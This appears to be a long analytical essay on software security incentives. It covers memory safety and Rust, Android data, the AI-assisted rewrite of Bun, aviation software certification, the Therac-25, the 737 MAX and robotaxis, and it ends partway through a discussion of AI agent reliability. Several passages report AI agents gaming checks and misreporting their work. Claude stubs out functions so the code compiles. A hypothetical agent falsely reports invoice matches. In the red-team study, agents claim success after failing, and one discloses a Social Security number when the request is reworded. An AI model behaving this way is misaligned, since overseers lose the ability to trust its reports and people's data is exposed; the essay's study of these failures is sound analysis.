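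Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the Secure by Design campaign, left CISA in April 2025 under the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer. A third senior adviser, Jack Cable, had left at the end of Biden's term. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would evolve but the agency remained committed to the principles, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign*.

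A month before Lord and Zabierek left, the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it didn't mention the pledge. CISA couldn't punish companies, but they objected to its pressure because they worried it was in effect trying to regulate software. A voluntary standard can later become a legal one.

In November 2026, Lord and Zabierek launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, to build on their Secure by Design work at CISA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). The institute will measure the state of software security, try to change market and policy incentives, and try to raise public expectations of software makers (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*). Independent measurement would fill the pledge's biggest gap, but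 the institute is still asking for donations.

The institute's first podcast series is about why memory errors have persisted for decades. It began on the 30th anniversary of "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", an article in which a hacker called Aleph One explained how to exploit buffer overflows, a kind of memory error.

### How memory errors work

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for some data. An attacker might exploit a buffer overflow in a hotel's booking program like this:

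1. The program, written in the language C, sets aside 20 bytes for a guest's surname. Nearby, it keeps the address of the instructions it will run next.
2. The attacker enters a "surname" 60 characters long.
3. The program copies all 60 characters without checking the length, and the extra ones overwrite the address.
4. The attacker has chosen those characters so that the new address leads to the attacker's own instructions, which the computer then runs.

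A use-after-free needs no overlong input:

1. The program stores a guest's record, and two parts of the program keep a note of where it is.
2. The guest cancels, and one part releases the memory for other uses.
3. The attacker sends data that the program happens to store in the same place.
4. The other part follows its old note and treats the attacker's data as the guest's record. If the record includes a field for staff privileges, the attacker may now have them.

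Modern computers have defences that make both attacks harder, though skilled attackers often get around them. A memory-safe language removes the cause by preventing programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. Java does this partly with a garbage collector, which frees unused memory as the program runs. Garbage collection gives programmers less control over the machine, so operating system developers have mostly stayed with C and its descendant C++.

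Rust gives programmers similar control without most of the danger. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, and Rust releases the memory automatically, once, when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but not for longer than the owner keeps it. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, enforces this rule. It would reject the booking program with the leftover note, so no hotel would ever run the flawed version.

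Overflows are different because the compiler usually can't determine in advance how long a surname will be. Rust therefore checks the length while the program runs and stops the program if the data won't fit. The crash disrupts the front desk, but it doesn't give the attacker control.

Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, require operations that Rust's compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe", where a mistake can still cause a memory error. Bae (2026) describes in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* how Microsoft researchers found such errors in Rust's own core and standard libraries. Code outside any unsafe block could trigger some of them, so Rust's guarantee depends on the underlying unsafe code being correct.

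### Android since 2019

Google's Android team began moving new work to memory-safe languages around 2019. The table combines figures from The Hacker News (2025), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory errors found in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Under 20% |

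The number of memory errors in Android fell by 84% in five years. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 flaws of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. In that case, part of the fall in memory errors' share of all flaws came from growth in the other kinds. A memory-safe language like Rust doesn't prevent other kinds of flaws, such as a missing login requirement.

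By November 2025, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and it fixed that one before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++.

One flaw is a tiny sample, but by the usual statistical rule, a true average above about 5.6 flaws would rarely produce only one, so the rate is probably below 1.1 per million lines. A bigger problem is that people have searched the C and C++ code for longer. Even if further searching found a hundred times as many flaws in the Rust code, its flaw density would still be about one-fiftieth that of the C and C++ code.

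Safer code was also easier to work on. Google's rollback rate, the share of changes withdrawn because they caused problems, was about four times lower for medium and large changes in Rust than for similar changes in C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but nobody assigned the languages at random. Teams may have kept C++ for the most awkward jobs, which would make Rust look better than it is. Google also promotes Rust and measured its own product. Still, these results suggest that Google didn't have to give up speed for security, although the economic models assume a vendor must.

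Memory errors may not stay at their 2025 share of flaws. Android's November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). If AI tools are finding many of these in old C++ code, memory errors could temporarily make up a larger share again, even though new code is safer.

### Why new code matters most

Google left most of Android's old code in place, and most of Android was still written in unsafe languages in 2024. Memory errors fell anyway, because they are most common in new code. Old code gradually becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, as long as nobody changes it much.

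Google models this as exponential decay, in which people remove the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year. In its simulation, a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average:

flaws left after t years = flaws at the start × e^(−t/2.5)

Suppose a program contains 1,000 memory errors and people remove them at a continuous rate of 40% a year. If programmers add 400 a year, the total stays at 1,000. If all new code is safe from today, 670 of the old errors remain after one year, 135 after five years and 18 after ten. The five-year figure matches Google's estimate that new code in Android and its Chromium browser project has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The longer flaw lifetimes in a 2022 study of free software give a ratio of 3.4.

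In Google's simulation, new work moves to memory-safe languages over ten years, since a real company can't switch all its programmers at once, and the program doubles in size every six years. The number of memory errors still drops sharply by the end, even though the program contains more unsafe code than at the start.

The formula is probably too optimistic about the oldest flaws. Researchers can calculate how long a flaw lasted only after somebody finds it, so the average leaves out flaws that stay hidden for decades. The AI models of 2026 have found many of those, including the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Writing new code in memory-safe languages prevents new memory errors, but some old ones may persist much longer than Google assumed.

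### The January 2026 date

In October 2024, CISA and the FBI tried to get other companies to plan the same move. They told makers of software for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to publish a memory-safety plan for existing products by 1 January 2026. They wrote that missing this deadline would be "dangerous" and would significantly raise the risk to national security. But the January 2025 update (CISA, 2025) still described the guidance as voluntary.

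No one knows how many makers met the date, because CISA keeps no central scorecard. The agency continued to promote memory-safe languages after Lord and Zabierek left, and in June CISA (2025) and the NSA published a guide to adopting them. Even a full count of plans would show only how many companies had made a promise. Checking whether they were keeping it would require measuring how much of their new code was in memory-safe languages, as Google does for Android.

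### Microsoft in 2002

Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme is the strongest case of a vendor reforming under pressure from customers. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in its web server software, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Soon afterwards, Microsoft began the halt in Windows development that Shapiro describes in his book.

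Besides training, Microsoft made a series of security checks compulsory for most of its products in 2004 and issued an update to Windows XP that turned on the firewall by default. By its own count, it fixed 65 flaws in Windows XP in the first year after release and 36 in the first year of Windows Vista, which it built under the new rules. Far more people were looking for flaws by the time Vista came out in 2007, so the improvement was probably larger than the drop from 65 to 36.

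Policymakers also pressed Microsoft, according to the Lawfare account, but no law required the changes. The episode is evidence for the self-correction argument because failures cost customers money, customers threatened to leave, and the company changed how it built its products.

The new checks caught many mistakes, but most of the code stayed in C and C++, where programmers could keep making them. In 2024, Google still estimated that memory errors made up about 70% of flaws across the industry. That same year, after the review board's report, Nadella gave employees almost the same instruction that Gates had given 22 years earlier. Pressure from customers seems to have changed Microsoft's priorities for some years, but not permanently.

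### What most vendors lack

Google and Microsoft could spread the cost of reform over a huge number of users. If 8,500 people stop their normal work for two months, a company loses about 1,400 person-years of labour. At an assumed $150,000 per person-year, that is roughly $210 million, or about 50 cents each for 400 million users. A hypothetical vendor with 85 programmers and 4,000 customers would spend $2.1 million on the same pause, or about $530 per customer.

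Microsoft could also delay without losing many customers, because most offices already ran Windows in 2002 and switching would have been costly. Its example is therefore a poor guide to how companies behave in a new and crowded market.

Google says it moved Android to safer languages because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Much of this work fell to Google's own engineers, who had to investigate each flaw, write the patch and run the tools that searched for more. A company that patches rarely, or leaves its customers to deal with flaws, saves much less by preventing them.

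Google also had the expertise to make the change practical. It built tools that let Rust and C++ code work together and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve them. Smaller vendors can now use much of that work for free, so some of the obstacles Google faced in 2019 are gone. The timing of the change also depended partly on the technology, since Rust had no stable version until 2015.

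### Rewriting old code with AI

Until recently, rewriting a large program in a safer language was usually too expensive to consider. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, is an exception. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days.

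Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested the process on three files. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and every failing test. At one point Claude made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, so Sumner changed its instructions.

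One of the errors the reviewing copies caught was a use-after-free in the new Rust code. Bun had passed memory to a C library, and Rust freed it while the library was still using it. The compiler accepted this because it can't check what a C library does. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, many of them for similar calls to C libraries.

The translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He writes that the team would never have done that: "The realistic alternative was to do nothing". The new version fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one and introduced 19 known new bugs, all since fixed. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

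Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and benefits from the publicity. But Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the company does rely on the new version. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blames Sumner's habits more than the language, and writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) that Sumner used to jump into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve. Sumner agrees that other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs. His team also improved its tools for finding memory leaks, so not every fix is due to Rust.

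Many old programs would be harder to translate than Bun. Bun's tests made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Claude could find out whether each part still worked. A 20-year-old firewall program may have few tests and nobody left who understands it. Without enough tests, developers can still check a translation by feeding the same inputs to the old and new versions and looking for differences. Google used this method when it replaced giflib, an image library written in C, although the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

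A faithful translation also preserves mistakes in a program's logic. Bun's old code had an error that could make it write one place past the end of a list. Claude copied the error into the Rust version, which crashed where the old code could have damaged memory. If the old code had failed to check a password, the Rust version would have too. Seven of the ten types on MITRE's list of exploited flaws are not memory errors, and changing languages does little to prevent most of them.

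Cheaper fixes can make up for weak incentives. In the earlier example, the vendor had to spend $7 million on a fix and a delay to prevent $10 million of harm, so it would fix the flaw only if it bore more than 70% of that harm. If AI cut both costs by 90%, the vendor would pay $700,000 and would fix the flaw if it bore more than 7%. Saving time may matter even more than saving wages, since Bun's 11-day effort avoided a year without new features.

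The choice of language has also become easier to reverse. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), said that languages used to lock a project in and increasingly don't. A company that starts in an unsafe language to get to market quickly can now plan to translate the program later. This makes "sell first, fix later" less harmful if the company does translate it, but attackers can exploit the flaws until then.

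A vendor that bears none of the harm still has no reason to spend even $700,000. Cheap rewriting makes it easier to test whether incentives explain why insecure code persists. For most of the past 30 years, a company that kept its old C code could truthfully say that replacing it would take years and might break the product. If makers of office-network equipment are still selling the same code in 2029, when a translation may cost less than an engineer's salary, technical difficulty will be a much weaker explanation for keeping it.

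## Safety-critical software under regulation

Makers of phones and office software can mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check their code. Airliners depend on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people, and a regulator must approve a new type of aircraft, including its software, before airlines can carry passengers in it. If requirements like this reliably produce better software, the lack of them is probably a major cause of the flaws in ordinary products.

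### How regulators approve airliner software

Most developers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as a way of meeting their rules. Engineers first assess the whole system to work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. That determines the software's level, from A to E, and how many objectives the developer has to meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the number of objectives for each level.

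| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target failure rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion or less | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million or less | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Looser than level C | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

Guides differ slightly on the last column, with some giving 30 for level A. An independent check means that someone other than the author verifies the work, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level and submit evidence. By contrast, the supplier attestations introduced after the SolarWinds attack usually required only a signature.

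The standard also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, which takes two tests here:

1. At 300 feet with the wheels up, the warning sounds.
2. At 300 feet with the wheels down, it stays silent.

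Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the result on its own, so the developer has to add a third test, at 35,000 feet with the wheels up. If a programmer had typed 50,000 feet instead of 500, the software would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

The target for aircraft is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also note that the target excludes software faults. The committee behind an earlier version of the standard looked for a way to estimate how often software would fail and found none it could trust. Regulators therefore approve software based on how its developers wrote and checked it,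 without a measured failure rate.

### Why testing cannot establish the rate

If a program fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

If a booking system handles 3,000 reservations without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 reservations. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours, they would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers.

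Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average to appear.

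Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the system for 22 times as long as they expected it to run before the next failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Any fix can also introduce a new fault.

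Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a wrong result in any hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't. Experiments have found that separate versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so voting helps much less than it would if the failures were independent.

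A developer's good record doesn't fill the gap either. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software in all ten of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should still expect about a 1 in 12 chance of failure in the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still found little hard evidence that the practices in safety standards make software more reliable, although faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests possible.

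### The record and the price

Even so, the safety record is very good. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, and no known investigation has attributed a fatal airliner crash to certified code that failed to meet its written requirements. In one close call, in 2008, a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false data that the flight control software couldn't handle, and the aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

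Most estimates of what certified code costs come from companies that sell certification tools or advice. NASA's Space Shuttle flight software gives a rough idea of the upper end, though NASA used its own process. In the mid-1990s, about 260 people maintained its 420,000 lines for about $35 million a year, or $83 a line per year, and three successive versions had one known error each. At that rate, the 5 million lines of Rust in Android would cost more than $400 million a year. A hotel would not want to pay that rate for its booking system, so a lot of ordinary software should be less reliable than an aircraft's.

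### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. One fault appeared when an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire a beam at the strength meant for X-rays without the metal target that was normally in the beam's path.

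The same fault had caused only harmless failures in the previous model, the Therac-20, because separate electrical safeguards blew a fuse and stopped the beam. The makers of the Therac-25 left most of those safeguards out and relied on software. Nobody had treated the blown fuses as a warning, which counts against the hope that small failures will reveal the cause of large ones.

After the second overdose, the company blamed a switch, replaced it and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. It later told a hospital in Texas that an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed the machine onto the market because it resembled earlier models, and had not tested its software.

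The rules became stricter afterwards, although other dangerous devices also contributed. A 1990 law required American hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries caused by devices. Since 1997 the FDA has required manufacturers to control and document how they design devices, including how they validate software.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down in some conditions, based on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down. The code did what Boeing had specified, so checking it against its requirements would not have revealed the danger.

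Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of the software in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. It also gave the FAA incomplete information about how powerful the software had become. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that this arrangement created conflicts of interest. Anderson described a similar problem in the Common Criteria, under which vendors pay for their own evaluations.

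Regulators also reacted slowly. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came more than four months after the first. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees who act on its behalf.

### The A320 recall

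On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down and lost about 100 feet. The fall caused 22 minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that indexes official accident records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of both Airbus and the FAA, opened an investigation the next day. Its investigators watched Thales examine the computers it had made to control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

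On 28 November, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data those computers need. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day, and the European order required operators to fix affected aircraft before they flew again (FLYER, 2025). For most aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous version of the software. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed fixing (Airbus, 2025), so airlines had dealt with more than 98% of them in three days. Equifax, by comparison, had not installed a patch everywhere it was needed after two months.

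The repair exposed some weaknesses. Airbus didn't know exactly which software version each aircraft had, and at least one major airline had too few of the devices used to load the software, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). Some older aircraft needed a new computer.

The approval process had also missed a familiar hazard. Daniels (2026) says in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that engineers have long known how to protect software against radiation, for instance by keeping three copies of important data. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, guesses that the update added a function without enough protection, but the investigation was still open in May 2026.

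Aviation seems to have learned from Boeing's 737 MAX disaster, since industry executives told reporters that it had changed how manufacturers respond. This is self-correction across a whole industry, but it followed 346 deaths, and airlines were legally required to install the fix.

### Safe from accidents, open to attackers

Regulated industries were often much weaker against deliberate attacks on their products. In 2008, researchers used a radio to reprogram an implantable defibrillator and make it deliver a shock. In 2017, the FDA announced that about 465,000 pacemakers needed a software update because a nearby attacker could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. The FBI warned in 2022 that, by one estimate, 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities.

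The FDA had published advice on security for years, but its rules focused on accidents. Those rules may have discouraged some repairs, because manufacturers often believed, usually wrongly, that security patches needed new approval. Since March 2023, a US law has required anyone seeking approval for a new connected device to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide updates and list the device's software components. Devices already in hospitals are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer changes them and applies again.

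Cars had the same weakness. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist drove it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Aviation has a separate standard, DO-326A, for deliberate attacks, because a failure rate is useful only if dangerous inputs arrive by chance, and an attacker can choose them.

These devices bear on the objection from software because their makers were regulated, faced lawsuits and employed careful engineers, yet still shipped elementary security flaws. They may have lacked an incentive specific to security. Few patients have been shown to have died because someone hacked their device, so regulators and plaintiffs had not pressed manufacturers on security as they had on accidents.

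### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are probably the closest existing case of AI agents overseen by a safety regulator. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and its benchmark depends on several adjustments, such as for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. But the comparison uses crash reports that federal regulators require, so outsiders can check it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a large difference. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had crashes serious enough to report to the police at a rate 68% lower than humans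 did. According to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, that study covered 50 million miles up to 2024, and Austin was an exception.

The evidence is weaker for deaths. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without a fatal crash, the 3/n rule would only put its fatal crash rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the American average for all driving. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the institute also warned that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Crash rates also leave out near misses. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, where the school district said the violations had continued after an earlier fix.

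Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, operated under the same Californian permit system. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

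Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which came to little more than $2 million. The permit system removed Cruise's cars from the road before they had done much more harm, although it didn't make Cruise as safe as Waymo. A software company whose product leaks data can normally keep selling the product while it investigates.

### Which causes could apply to AI agents

Good safety records have at least five possible causes, and the cases differ enough to say something about each.

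| Possible cause | Airliners | Therac-25 | Waymo | Most business software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator's approval before use | Yes | Only a light review | In some states | No |
| Liability for injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom relevant |
| Independent investigation | Yes | Not at first | Partly | Rare |
| Slow change | Yes | Mostly; it reused older code | No | No |
| A narrow task | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Varies |

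The Therac-25 had a narrow task, reused older code and was made by a company that victims could sue, but those advantages were not enough to make it safe. Waymo updates its software often, so safety doesn't always require slow change. This leaves approval and independent investigation as the most likely explanations, but four cases are too few to be sure. Waymo may be unusually careful, and all the regulated products here can cause visible physical injuries, which make people demand rules.

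Regulators would find it hard to apply approval to general-purpose agents. A developer following DO-178C tests code against written requirements, and a requirement like "do whatever the customer asks" is barely testable. Test coverage wouldn't help much either. An AI model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers and very little on branches in its code, so a handful of requests might run nearly every statement without testing much of the model's behaviour. A regulator could more easily approve an agent for one job, such as issuing refunds of up to $200. Even a robotaxi has a fairly narrow task, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

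Liability could apply to agents that injure people, as it does to cars. But much of the harm agents do is likely to be financial, and the law leaves most financial harm to contracts.

Independent investigation should transfer best to AI agents. An agent's actions can leave a detailed log, so investigators can find out what it did without a complete theory of how it works. They would need a legal right to the logs, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked, and the power to publish their findings. The Therac-25 accidents show why the manufacturer shouldn't be the only one investigating.

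Slow change would hurt companies that compete by releasing better models every few months. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing a trusted design as little as possible, so that its record stays relevant, but retraining a model can change its behaviour everywhere at once. If an agent completes 10 million tasks without a serious failure before its maker replaces it, the 3/n rule supports a serious failure rate below 3 in 10 million for the old version, but that record is very little evidence about the new one. Makers could at least keep old versions available, so that customers can go back to one after a bad update, as the airlines did.

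A company can limit what an agent is able to do even if the agent's task is broad. Littlewood and Strigini describe how British nuclear regulators would not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection has to get it from separate safety systems. A company could similarly let an agent handle its invoices but have a short, separate program block any payment above $500. Engineers can test that program thoroughly, which they can't do for the agent. The method works only for harms that someone can define in advance, and no short program could recognise every piece of bad advice the agent might give a customer.

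## Tests of whether buyers can judge an AI agent's reliability

Few countries require approval before a company sells a general-purpose agent, so buyers mostly have to judge its reliability themselves. Their ability to do this depends on the type of failure, and the same agent can be an experience good in one job and a credence good in another.

### Visible, rare and hidden failures

Suppose a hotel gives an agent three jobs. The agent draws up staff rotas, and one in 20 leaves the front desk empty for a shift. It tidies up old reservations, and once in 10,000 tasks it destroys the live data. It also compares suppliers' invoices with delivery notes, but for one invoice in 20 it reports a match without comparing anything, so the hotel pays for towels that never came. The staff notice only 1% of these false matches.

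| Job | Type of failure | How often it happens | Chance that the hotel notices at least one in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rotas | Visible and frequent | 1 in 20 | Over 99.99% |
| Tidying reservations | Visible and rare | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| Checking invoices | Hidden | 1 in 20 | 10% |

For rotas, reliability is an experience good, because the hotel will find out within weeks whether the agent is reliable and can switch to another if it isn't. For invoices, it is close to a credence good, because the trial will produce about 10 false matches and the hotel will probably notice none of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also covers errors that go unnoticed until they have affected later actions. If the agent also updates the hotel's stock records, for example, it will count the missing towels as delivered.

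Buyers can easily see when an agent has destroyed data, but they can learn almost nothing from a short trial about how likely that is. By the 3/n rule, 200 clean tasks show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, which is 150 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. A rival agent that destroyed data once in 100,000 tasks would pass the same trial 99.8% of the time, compared with 98% for this one. The hotel would need about 30,000 clean tasks to be confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. At 100 tasks a day, that would take 300 days, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then.

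The vendor can learn far more. If it serves 10 million tasks a day, the same flaw destroys data about 1,000 times a day, and even if the vendor detected only a tenth of those cases, it would have 100 a day to study. This helps with step 3 of the self-correction argument, in which the vendor finds the cause and fixes it, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between vendors, because the buyer can't see those cases.

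Vendors can also miss problems that affect many customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three overlapping changes made Anthropic's coding agent worse in March and April 2026. One of them lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Anthropic wrote that it had trouble at first telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its own use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. Customers correctly noticed that something had changed, but the symptoms they saw varied so much that they could hardly have worked out the cause, which took the vendor weeks to find.

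### How reliability has changed

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from the share of tasks an agent completes. The team includes both authors of *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect unreliable agents to fail commercially. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, steps and costs are when it repeats a task.
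- Robustness is how well it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules of its job, and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

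The part of the consistency score that concerns results uses this formula, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give only 0.04.

Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced the February version with 14 models, reported similar results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The tracker has no results yet for later models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

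The gap between accuracy and reliability is probably smaller than it looks. An agent that fails five times out of five scores 1 for outcome consistency, the same as one that succeeds every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed 17% of its tasks but scored 0.80 on this measure, close to the four most reliable agents, which scored between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent that went from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding would gain little on this measure, though any buyer would notice the difference. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and it also has little room to rise because most agents already score above 0.9.

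An agent's ability to flag its likely errors matters more to buyers than the overall trend, because buyers could check only the flagged answers and catch many failures that would otherwise stay hidden. The researchers asked each agent how confident it was after every task. For each agent, they then calculated the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which it had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, which completed 80% of its tasks, scored 0.54, and the best score was 0.75. The average confidence of recent models has become more accurate, but an agent that correctly predicts a 20% failure rate may still be poor at identifying which tasks it failed.

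Recent models broke the rules of the airline tasks less often than older ones, and most violations were not severe. The most common type was a wrong charge or refund. Passengers will probably complain if they lose money, but they have no reason to report an error in their favor, so the airline may not learn about those errors.

### Agents that report success after failing

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes AI agents that said they had finished a job when they hadn't. In February 2026 the team used the open-source software OpenClaw to set up six agents with email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

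The eleven main case studies cover many kinds of failure. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to someone who had no right to see them. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it, but disclosed it when he asked for the whole email. In three cases, an agent gave a misleading account of its own work:

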